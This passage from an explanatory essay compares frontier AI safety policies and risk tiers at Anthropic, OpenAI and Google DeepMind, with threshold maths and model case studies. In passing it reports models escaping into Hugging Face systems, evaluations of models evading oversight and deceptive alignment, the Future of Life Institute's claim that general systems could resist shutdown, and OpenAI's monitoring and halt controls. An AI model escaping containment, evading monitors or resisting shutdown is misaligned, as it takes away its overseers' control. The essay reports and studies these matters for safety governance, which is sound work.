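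The gap between the two columns is clear at the second threshold, where Anthropic recommends security roughly at level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation, but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Version 3 also calls for a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a set of public goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding but promises to grade itself on. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report in which it weighs the dangers of its models against their benefits. It must also address whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the industry recommendation.

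### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI has two thresholds in each of three tracked categories. High describes abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which means that they make a known kind of attack easier or more common. Critical describes abilities that carry a real risk of creating a "qualitatively new threat vector", a way of causing severe harm for which there is little precedent. The definitions below paraphrase version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025:

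| Category | High | Safeguards at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Strong security; protection against misuse before external release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological one unaided |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
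| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career assistant would | Strong security | Fully automates AI research |

The High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. To judge this, OpenAI compares the novice's chances with the model to their chances with only the tools available in 2021. Safeguards against misuse can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for people who get around the refusals, or limiting access to trusted users.

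Earlier versions of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI removed in 2025 because they played no operational part in its safety work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the two remaining thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". A capability ladder could have kept the lower levels, but they had little use in a policy about when to add safeguards.

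### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the company's framework since May 2024, the latest being version 3.1 from April 2026. The framework has CCLs for three kinds of misuse and for AI research, and recommends a security level for each. The numbers refer to RAND's scale, except that "2+" is Google DeepMind's own addition:

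| Domain | A model reaches the CCL if it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | Does the same for high-impact attacks | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe results | 2+ |
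| AI research: acceleration | Has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can replace any Google team working on better AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

A model reaches the threshold for cyber attacks, for example, when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add to expected harm at severe scale. Level 2+ security adds background checks, simulated attacks, round-the-clock incident response and other measures to protect against insiders and well-funded criminals. Before external release, Google DeepMind must also develop and test safeguards against misuse and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

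Google DeepMind chose not to recommend more security for this threshold. Powerful states might want to steal such a model, but the company expects automated defence and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage. It therefore judges that the harm to innovation from more security would probably outweigh the benefit. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) thus reflects both the danger of an ability and a judgement about how much protection is justified.

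In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other applies when a model is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model at a tracked level needs a review of the remaining risk, but no safety case. The outside analysis of version 3.1 describes the new tier as one of that version's main improvements.

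### When the safeguards are not ready

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that did not yet exist, the company could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. These could include blocking some answers, handing risky subjects to a weaker model or moving the weights to an isolated network. If such measures were not enough, the company would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

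These rules did not depend on what other companies did. Williams and Freund trace the commitment to pause to the first version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic removed it in version 3, arguing that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Anthropic also worried that some of the protections it had in mind for its higher levels, which were still undefined, might be impossible without help from governments or rivals. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

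How much the change matters depends partly on how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by an Anthropic employee, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had expressly reserved the right to do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. But to revise a public promise, the company has to announce that it is changing its mind. Without the promise, Anthropic can carry on with no such announcement, although it must still explain its reasoning in a Risk Report.

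Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy retains two conditional commitments to delay, both for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has good safeguards. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

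Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither commitment covers the case Anthropic uses to justify the change, in which some rivals press ahead without adequate protection, and neither requires a pause over a model that can help make biological weapons but cannot automate AI research. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

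OpenAI's rule for Critical models sounds stricter, requiring the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework did not contain such a standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 outside analysis, noted that the responses to Critical were still unspecified. OpenAI writes the standard itself, so it can end the halt by deciding what safeguards would be enough and putting them in place.

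The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 and the findings about Astra in August both tested this rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra could not restart until they met stricter security rules. Smaller training runs continued.

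As part of the new safeguards, OpenAI began to scan the internal activity of its stronger models for signs of trouble whenever they used tools in this kind of training or in tests, and other automated systems investigated anything suspicious. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false, they were expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

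In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out that level, OpenAI still said it would make the update. The Critical designation followed two weeks later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release with much stronger protection against harmful cyber actions.

OpenAI published further measures on November 18, with separate ones for research, internal use and external release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, staff can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

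Google DeepMind's framework has no general rule about halting development. A model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse cannot go to outside users until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, but staff may use it and keep developing it without the deployment safeguards. For the AI research CCLs, the safeguards must also be ready before high-risk internal use. Security requirements apply throughout, although Google DeepMind may accept less than the recommended level if it considers existing protection adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same level.

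All three policies now allow a developer to take its rivals into account. In 2023, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models when it judged how much danger its own added. Google DeepMind now reasons that if similar models are already available with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

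Anthropic can use a similar argument to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must approve it. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning and describe what it has done to raise public awareness of the danger.

### The legal weight of a published policy

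Developers wrote the first safety policies voluntarily. Anthropic reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act have since begun to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. A developer covered by these rules must therefore have a framework, even if it still writes the thresholds.

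A developer's public safety policy and its legal compliance documents can be separate. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets the legal requirements through other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. One reason is that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while SB 53 gives such terms specific legal thresholds. Changing the voluntary policy does not by itself change Anthropic's legal obligations.

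Capability ladders have no comparable legal role. The laws concern how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A developer that announced its model had reached "Expert AGI" or OpenAI's "Innovator" stage would still have to explain what harm the model could do and how it planned to prevent that harm.

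## Where to draw the lines on each kind of scale

People use a capability ladder to compare AI systems and track progress over years, so its levels should stay fixed and each step should be about as informative as the next. A risk tier only has to mark the point where the developer should start doing something differently. That line has to be accurate, but precision elsewhere on the scale is mostly wasted.

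A misplaced line also has worse consequences on a risk tier than on a capability ladder. If Morris and colleagues had started their Expert level at the 85th percentile instead of the 90th, the only effect would have been different labels for a few systems. A developer that sets a capability threshold too high may release a dangerous model without enough protection. If it sets the threshold too low, it delays a useful product or pays for safeguards that prevent almost nothing.

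If the threshold for a level on a capability ladder changes, old and new ratings can't be compared until someone regrades the older systems. A developer may have good reason, however, to change the threshold for a risk tier when defences improve.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The simplest rule for placing a tier is to add a safeguard when the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

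q × a × e × H > C

Here q is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and a is how much that ability would raise the yearly chance of an attack. The safeguard costs C a year and stops a share e of those attacks, each of which would do damage H.

In an invented example, a model with a certain hacking ability would raise the yearly chance of a major attack by 1 percentage point, and each attack would do $10 billion of damage. A safeguard would stop half of these extra attacks and cost $20 million a year, including what honest users lose when it blocks them. If the model has the ability, the safeguard prevents an expected $50 million of harm a year. The safeguard is worth adding once the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 40%, because 40% of $50 million is $20 million.

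The developer estimates this chance with a test scored out of 100. The ability appears at a true score of 70, but measured scores contain error. The table shows the measured score at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile, for a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points and of 10. It assumes the errors follow a bell curve and the developer had no idea of the model's score before the test.

| Damage from one attack | Chance of the ability at which the safeguard pays | Line if the typical error is 5 points | Line if the typical error is 10 points |
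|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 40% | 69 | 67 |
| $100 billion | 4% | 61 | 52 |
| $1 trillion | 0.4% | 57 | 43 |

As the damage rises from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the line falls from 69 to 57 with the better test and from 67 to 43 with the worse one. A developer that follows the rule will sometimes add the safeguard to a model that probably lacks the ability, which is the reasoning behind a precautionary designation.

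An unreliable test justifies a more cautious, lower line only when missing a real danger costs more than adding an unnecessary safeguard. If an attack did only $6 billion of damage, the safeguard would be worth its cost only if the chance of an attack were above 67%, and the worse test would move the line up from 72 to 74.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also identifies three hard judgements that the formula leaves to whoever fills in the numbers: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to trade missed dangers against false alarms. Other industries are often stricter than the simple rule requires. Under a principle common in the nuclear industry, an operator must keep reducing a risk in the middle range until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A safeguard can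 therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

Some regulators also give extra weight to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the limit depended only on expected harm, it would be 1 in a million for an accident that kills 100, but it is 1 in 10 million.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using such a calculation to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds to decide whether a company may release a model. They don't recommend letting the calculation itself decide, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable and a company can easily understate them. They also found that companies setting thresholds mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was. This amounts to ignoring *a* in the formula,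 which can make a threshold too strict.

### Why tiers are few and cover one domain each

A line between two tiers is useful only if the developer acts differently on either side of it. In the example with $100 billion of damage and the better test, having one safeguard gives one line, at a test score of 61. If a stronger version cost another $180 million a year and stopped a further 40% of attacks, it would be worth the money once the chance that the model has the ability reached 45%, which would add a second line at 69. A third line would have no effect unless the developer had a third response available. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels for a similar reason.

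The quantities in the formula also differ between dangers. A filter for questions about pathogens does little to stop hacking, and a biology test may be much less reliable than a cybersecurity test. A single line for biology and cybersecurity would probably be too low for one and too high for the other.

One drawback of dividing risks into domains is that the risks a company accepts in each domain add up. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. The industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the sum of the three. An AI developer that adds a domain without tightening its other thresholds may accept more risk overall. To compare domains, it needs a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage.

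### The Oxford proposal for quantitative tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards a standard for risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results, defines tiers as categories of expected harm, each with responses that the developer specifies in advance. For example, an 85% chance of fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but if those chances rose to 95% and 5%, both might be unacceptable.

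Caputo and colleagues want developers to use numbers wherever the evidence allows. Where it doesn't, they want developers to write representative scenarios, assigning the top tier to each full scenario and lower tiers to partial versions of it. They would use capability thresholds only if scenarios fail too. Koessler and colleagues rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The two groups differ mostly in how soon they expect usable risk estimates.

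Caputo and colleagues thought cybersecurity was the best candidate for numerical thresholds because defenders have long experience and already report many incidents. They also expected minor harms to come before major ones, since AI would break into weak systems before well-defended ones. They were less hopeful about loss of control, where outcomes vary so much that their severity is hard to estimate.

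They recommend a safety buffer below each line, with larger buffers for less accurate tests and for higher tiers. Both recommendations follow from the expected-harm rule when the stakes are high. In the invented example with $100 billion of damage, the line is 9 points below the true threshold if the typical error is 5 points, and about 18 points below if the error is 10. With the 5-point error, raising the damage to $1 trillion widens the gap to 13 points.

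A developer would place a model in a tier before training, based on forecasts of its abilities, and check the tier again during training, after training and after release. A released model's tier may rise if, for example, someone discovers a new way around its filters.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose safeguards for a tier. A company could pick the cheapest combination that lowers the risk to an acceptable level. This would reward companies for inventing better safeguards. Or a regulator could require particular measures regardless of cost. That may make sense for preventing theft of a model's weights, or when the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

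In the memo, Caputo and colleagues say benefits should eventually count, but they consider them even harder to measure than risks, so their proposed standard concentrates on harm for now. That makes the tiers easier to build, but a tier that ignores lost benefits will tend to start too low. Caputo and colleagues also argue that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because otherwise the companies would choose how much danger to impose on everyone else.

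### Translating between the companies' cyber thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on a model's grade. The major developers' cyber thresholds are some way from this. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared them in July 2026:

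| Company | Cyber threshold | What triggers it | Compared with a world without generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | What the model can do | No |
| OpenAI | Critical | What the model can do | No |
| Google DeepMind | One critical capability level | Additional expected harm | Yes |
| Anthropic | None | – | – |

OpenAI bases its thresholds on capabilities, while Google DeepMind bases its single threshold on outcomes. OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's level describe roughly the same danger, but a model could reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's level, for instance if few criminals could get access to it. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical. Anthropic listed cyber attacks in version 2.2 of its policy as a danger that might need a threshold, then dropped the category in version 3 without setting one.

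Two models from April 2026 show the practical effect. In ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it six times. OpenAI rated its model High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's stronger model triggered nothing in its safety policy. Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations, but no cyber tier required it to.

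To put the thresholds on a common scale, Anterola and colleagues convert ability into expected yearly damage. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

They then estimate how much harm AI adds. In their model, criminals already make 50,000 ransomware attempts on large companies a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. Public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of which succeed, causing another $12 billion in damage. Across ten types of attack, the added damage comes to $67.9 billion a year.

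Finally, they adjust the total for who can use the model and compare it with $1 billion a year. They take that figure from California's SB 53, although the law applies it to a single incident.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
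| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

This translation shows that an outcome-based threshold depends on access as well as ability. It also gives auditors a target. Getting below $1 billion would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

The dollar figures are weakly supported. Anterola and colleagues used illustrative values for most of the inputs, including the effect of vetting users. They start from global cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders, which could more than halve the public-access total, though it would still be far above $1 billion.

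The total hardly depends on the ability being tested, which is a more serious problem for drawing a line. Most of the added harm comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, about 50 times the reference figure. The calculation supports limiting access to all such models, but it can't show at what point a model becomes dangerous.

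Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with fixed computation and supporting software and a preset number of attempts. They see the first completions as a real change in what AI can do, and propose higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

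They want the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough to trigger the threshold. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The chance of triggering the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

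The test results also cast doubt on the Oxford group's hope that minor incidents would give warning of major ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of its ten attempts at the simulated attack. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed six.

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a threshold for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of their frequency or chance of success against real events. Test results near a threshold can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic had set a twofold improvement in experts' scores as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a 1.97-fold improvement, but the trial was small and reported without a margin of error, so it is unclear which side of the line the model is on.

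A model crosses one proposed threshold for AI research if it makes AI improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. That trend needs to stay fixed, like the levels of a capability ladder. If the company kept updating it, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the threshold might never trigger.

### A single scale for both jobs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, proposed a combined scale in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It rates a system by how many of three properties the system has to a high degree. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks or complex actions with little human oversight. Generality means having a wide range of uses and being able to learn new tasks. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system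 does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
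| 3 | Strong in all three, which the institute calls AGI | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system is controllable and secure |
| 4 | Uses more than 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban on Tier 4 would last until countries agreed to lift it. As examples, the institute puts AlphaFold in Tier 1 because it is expert but narrow, and OpenAI's GPT-3 in the same tier because it was general but unreliable. OpenAI's o3, which was general and could answer doctoral-level science questions, is in Tier 2.

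One attraction of this scheme is that a regulator can make three judgements about a system and read off the requirements, without assessing each kind of attack separately. The scheme also covers loss of control better than tiers for particular weapons do. The Future of Life Institute argues that a system with all three properties could deceive people, make long-term plans and resist being turned off. Such a system would be in Tier 3 even if nobody had worked out how it might cause a disaster. A rule based on general properties is most useful in these cases, because expected-harm estimates are weakest there.

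For misuse, however, the number of properties a system has is a poor guide to danger. A narrow program that excelled at designing toxins would be in Tier 1 with AlphaFold and GPT-3. An audit might find the danger, but Tier 1 would not require the developer to keep the risk below a set level.

The scheme can also burden harmless systems. The institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and video games on its own, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That would put it in Tier 2 with o3, and its developer would need official approval in every country where people could use it. Under the expected-harm rule, MuZero would need no safeguards, because nobody could plausibly use it to hurt people.

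A bill in Congress also uses general ability as a legal trigger. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a plan in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

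The summary doesn't specify how many tasks count as a broad range or which people set the standard. *Levels of AGI* also leaves its list of tasks open, but that only leads to arguments about labels, whereas a person who violates the bill's ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

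A broad measure could instead serve as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer examination. Koessler and colleagues recommend using the amount of computation used in training this way. They consider it too poor a guide to danger to decide whether a project may go ahead, as it does in the Future of Life Institute's Tier 4. A ladder level could also serve as a filter. A model that reached Expert AGI, for example, would have to go through a full set of tests for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine its safeguards. Setting the level slightly too low would mainly lead to some unnecessary testing, but developers would still need another way to catch dangerous narrow models.

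## Why a model can reach a high risk tier without general ability

A model's level on a capability ladder depends on how well it does most tasks, but its risk tier can depend on a single dangerous ability. So a model that does most things worse than the average skilled person may still need strong safeguards.

### Two ways to combine ten scores

Suppose evaluators test an invented system on ten families of tasks and give each result as a percentile among skilled adults, as in *Levels of AGI*. The developer then improves the seven weakest families, and the evaluators test the system again:

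| Task family | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 95 | 95 |
| Translation | 90 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 70 |
| Essay writing | 45 | 60 |
| Law | 40 | 60 |
| Accounting | 40 | 60 |
| Visual puzzles | 35 | 60 |
| Managing a long project | 30 | 60 |
| Teaching | 20 | 60 |
| Learning a new skill | 10 | 60 |

In the first test, the system reaches the 50th percentile in only three families. Competent AGI (level 2) requires that percentile on most tasks, so the system is still an Emerging AGI (level 1). But suppose the developer's safety policy calls for safeguards once a model reaches the 90th percentile in virology. The system scores 95 there, which puts it in the higher risk tier. Its 90 in translation doesn't affect the tier because translation isn't a dangerous domain.

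In the second test, the system passes the 50th percentile in all ten families and becomes a Competent AGI. Its risk tier stays the same because its virology score hasn't changed. If the virology score fell from 95 to 85 and nothing else changed, the system would leave the risk tier but keep its ladder level.

If "most" means more than half, the ladder level depends on the system's sixth-best score, which rises from 40 to 60 between the tests. The risk tier depends only on the dangerous families:

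ladder level: set by the sixth-highest of x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀

higher risk tier: x ≥ T in at least one dangerous family

Here x is the system's percentile in a family and T is the threshold for that family.

The two scales disagree more often when systems' abilities are more uneven. Suppose three of the ten families are dangerous, each with a threshold at the 90th percentile, and a system's percentile in each family is a random number from 0 to 100, independent of the others. The system has a 27% chance of crossing at least one dangerous threshold. Its chance of reaching the 90th percentile in six or more families, which would make it an Expert AGI, is about 1 in 6,800. If every system instead had the same percentile in all ten families, both chances would be 10% and the two scales would always agree. Real models are somewhere in between, since training that improves one skill often improves others.

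Safety policies rarely define capability thresholds as percentiles of human performance. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help, so a model could reach it while knowing less than most specialists.

A threshold can also require several abilities at once, as Google DeepMind's critical capability levels (CCLs) can. Suppose an attacker needs a model at the 90th percentile in virology and the 50th in managing a long project. The invented system would fall short in the first test, when it scored 30 in project management, but qualify in the second. A risk tier depends more on general ability when the path to harm requires more abilities.

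### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, two months after Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. The agent could browse the web, run code and produce slides and spreadsheets. It was OpenAI's first product in the High tier for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025).

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the decision precautionary. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models were already close to the High threshold. OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements could together move a model past the threshold, even if each looked minor by itself.

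The test results were mixed:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Above the human average of 40% | No better than earlier models |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | OpenAI's best result so far | Below the median expert, who scored 42% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile | Below 80%, the experts' consensus score |
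| Biology questions that need a wide literature search | 4 of 10 correct | OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Virology questions that o3 usually got wrong | Failed | Similar to o3 |

Even within biology, the agent was therefore below the median expert on one test and above the 80th percentile on another. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, supplied the last two comparisons. It also ran two more sets of questions, but the product appeared to change during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. The agent scored lower than o3 on those sets, probably more because of this change than because of the model's ability.

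OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It answered knowledge questions about as well as a specialist, but it was weaker at tasks that required tools. Some of its mistakes could have wasted months of work and thousands of dollars for a person with some experience.

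The experts thought the model would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, but they worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, while the strongest evidence of uplift concerned people who were more experienced than novices.

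OpenAI did not rate the agent High in its other two categories. In cybersecurity, the agent performed about as well as o3 and could not complete either of two simulated attacks, even with a rough plan to follow. It did no better than earlier models on the tests for AI self-improvement. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, also concluded that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. The agent thus received the new designation with only a small gain in measured ability.

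The agent's general abilities were uneven too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it did as well as people or better in about half the cases on an internal test of professional tasks, and it clearly beat people on a data science test. But it scored only 45.5% on editing spreadsheets taken from real situations, compared with 71.3% for people.

The High designation led OpenAI to add safeguards specifically for biology. One automated filter checked whether a conversation was about biology. In testing, it caught 96% of such material, but about a quarter of what it flagged was about something else. A second model examined the flagged material and decided whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI also looked for and banned users who repeatedly sought dangerous help.

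In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. A developer that waits for a clear result may not get one until someone has misused the model. But acting early makes the rating less informative, because "High" then covers both models that can help a novice and models that only might.

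OpenAI soon made the same decision about the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. GPT-5 was well short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, partly because it could not store long-term memories, but OpenAI still considered biology safeguards necessary.

### The early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind faced a similar decision two weeks after ChatGPT agent's release, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses at once. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model knew enough about some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to reach the alert threshold for a CCL. A model at that CCL could substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

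An alert is a weaker finding than a designation that a model has reached the CCL. Google DeepMind needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached it, but put additional safeguards in place before release. The company pointed out that a real attacker would also need restricted materials and specialised skills, and that attempts often fail. It kept the details of its threat models secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check how close the company thought the model was to the CCL.

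The results in other domains were less worrying:

| Domain | What the tests found | CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Detailed technical knowledge and uplift at some stages | Undecided |
| Cybersecurity | Solved all 13 medium and 3 of 13 hard attack challenges | Not reached |
| AI research | Averaged 0.96 on a set of research tasks where the reference solutions score 1 | Not reached |
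| Deceptive alignment | Solved 3 of 11 challenges in understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 in acting unnoticed | Not reached |

Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore close to a CCL for hacking, even though it did worse than most people on the visual puzzles in Morris and colleagues' paper on jaggedness.

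A model can also excel in an area that has no risk tier. Deep Think scored 99.2% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary school students, compared with 88.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result would raise its standing on a capability ladder, but Google DeepMind has no CCL for mathematics.

### Models built for biology

Developers also train models specifically for biological research. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by giving GPT-5.5 more training in the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 63.2% on a test about laboratory experiments, up from 55.8% for GPT-5.5, while its abilities outside biology stayed about the same.

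On a ladder like the one in the invented example, an improvement in one family out of ten would rarely change a model's level. In this case, it didn't change the risk tier either. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High in biology, and neither model reached High for AI self-improvement.

Two models in the same tier can have quite different safeguards, depending on who uses them. ChatGPT agent was available to paying customers, so OpenAI trained it to withhold detailed help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and automated monitors could block its answers. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answers sophisticated biology questions without real-time blocking, but OpenAI restricts it to approved organisations with a legitimate research purpose, strong security and oversight of their own staff. The model still refuses requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI monitors for misuse.

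GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is less specialised than its name suggests. It keeps GPT-5.5's general abilities, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically in virology or the creation of biological threats. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer, did better on some of the biological risk tests. A developer that monitored only its specialised models could therefore miss a more dangerous general one.

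A company's safety policy covers only its own models. If a laboratory without such a policy trains a narrow biology model like AlphaFold, the model has no risk tier, however capable it is.

### Is human level the right line to watch?

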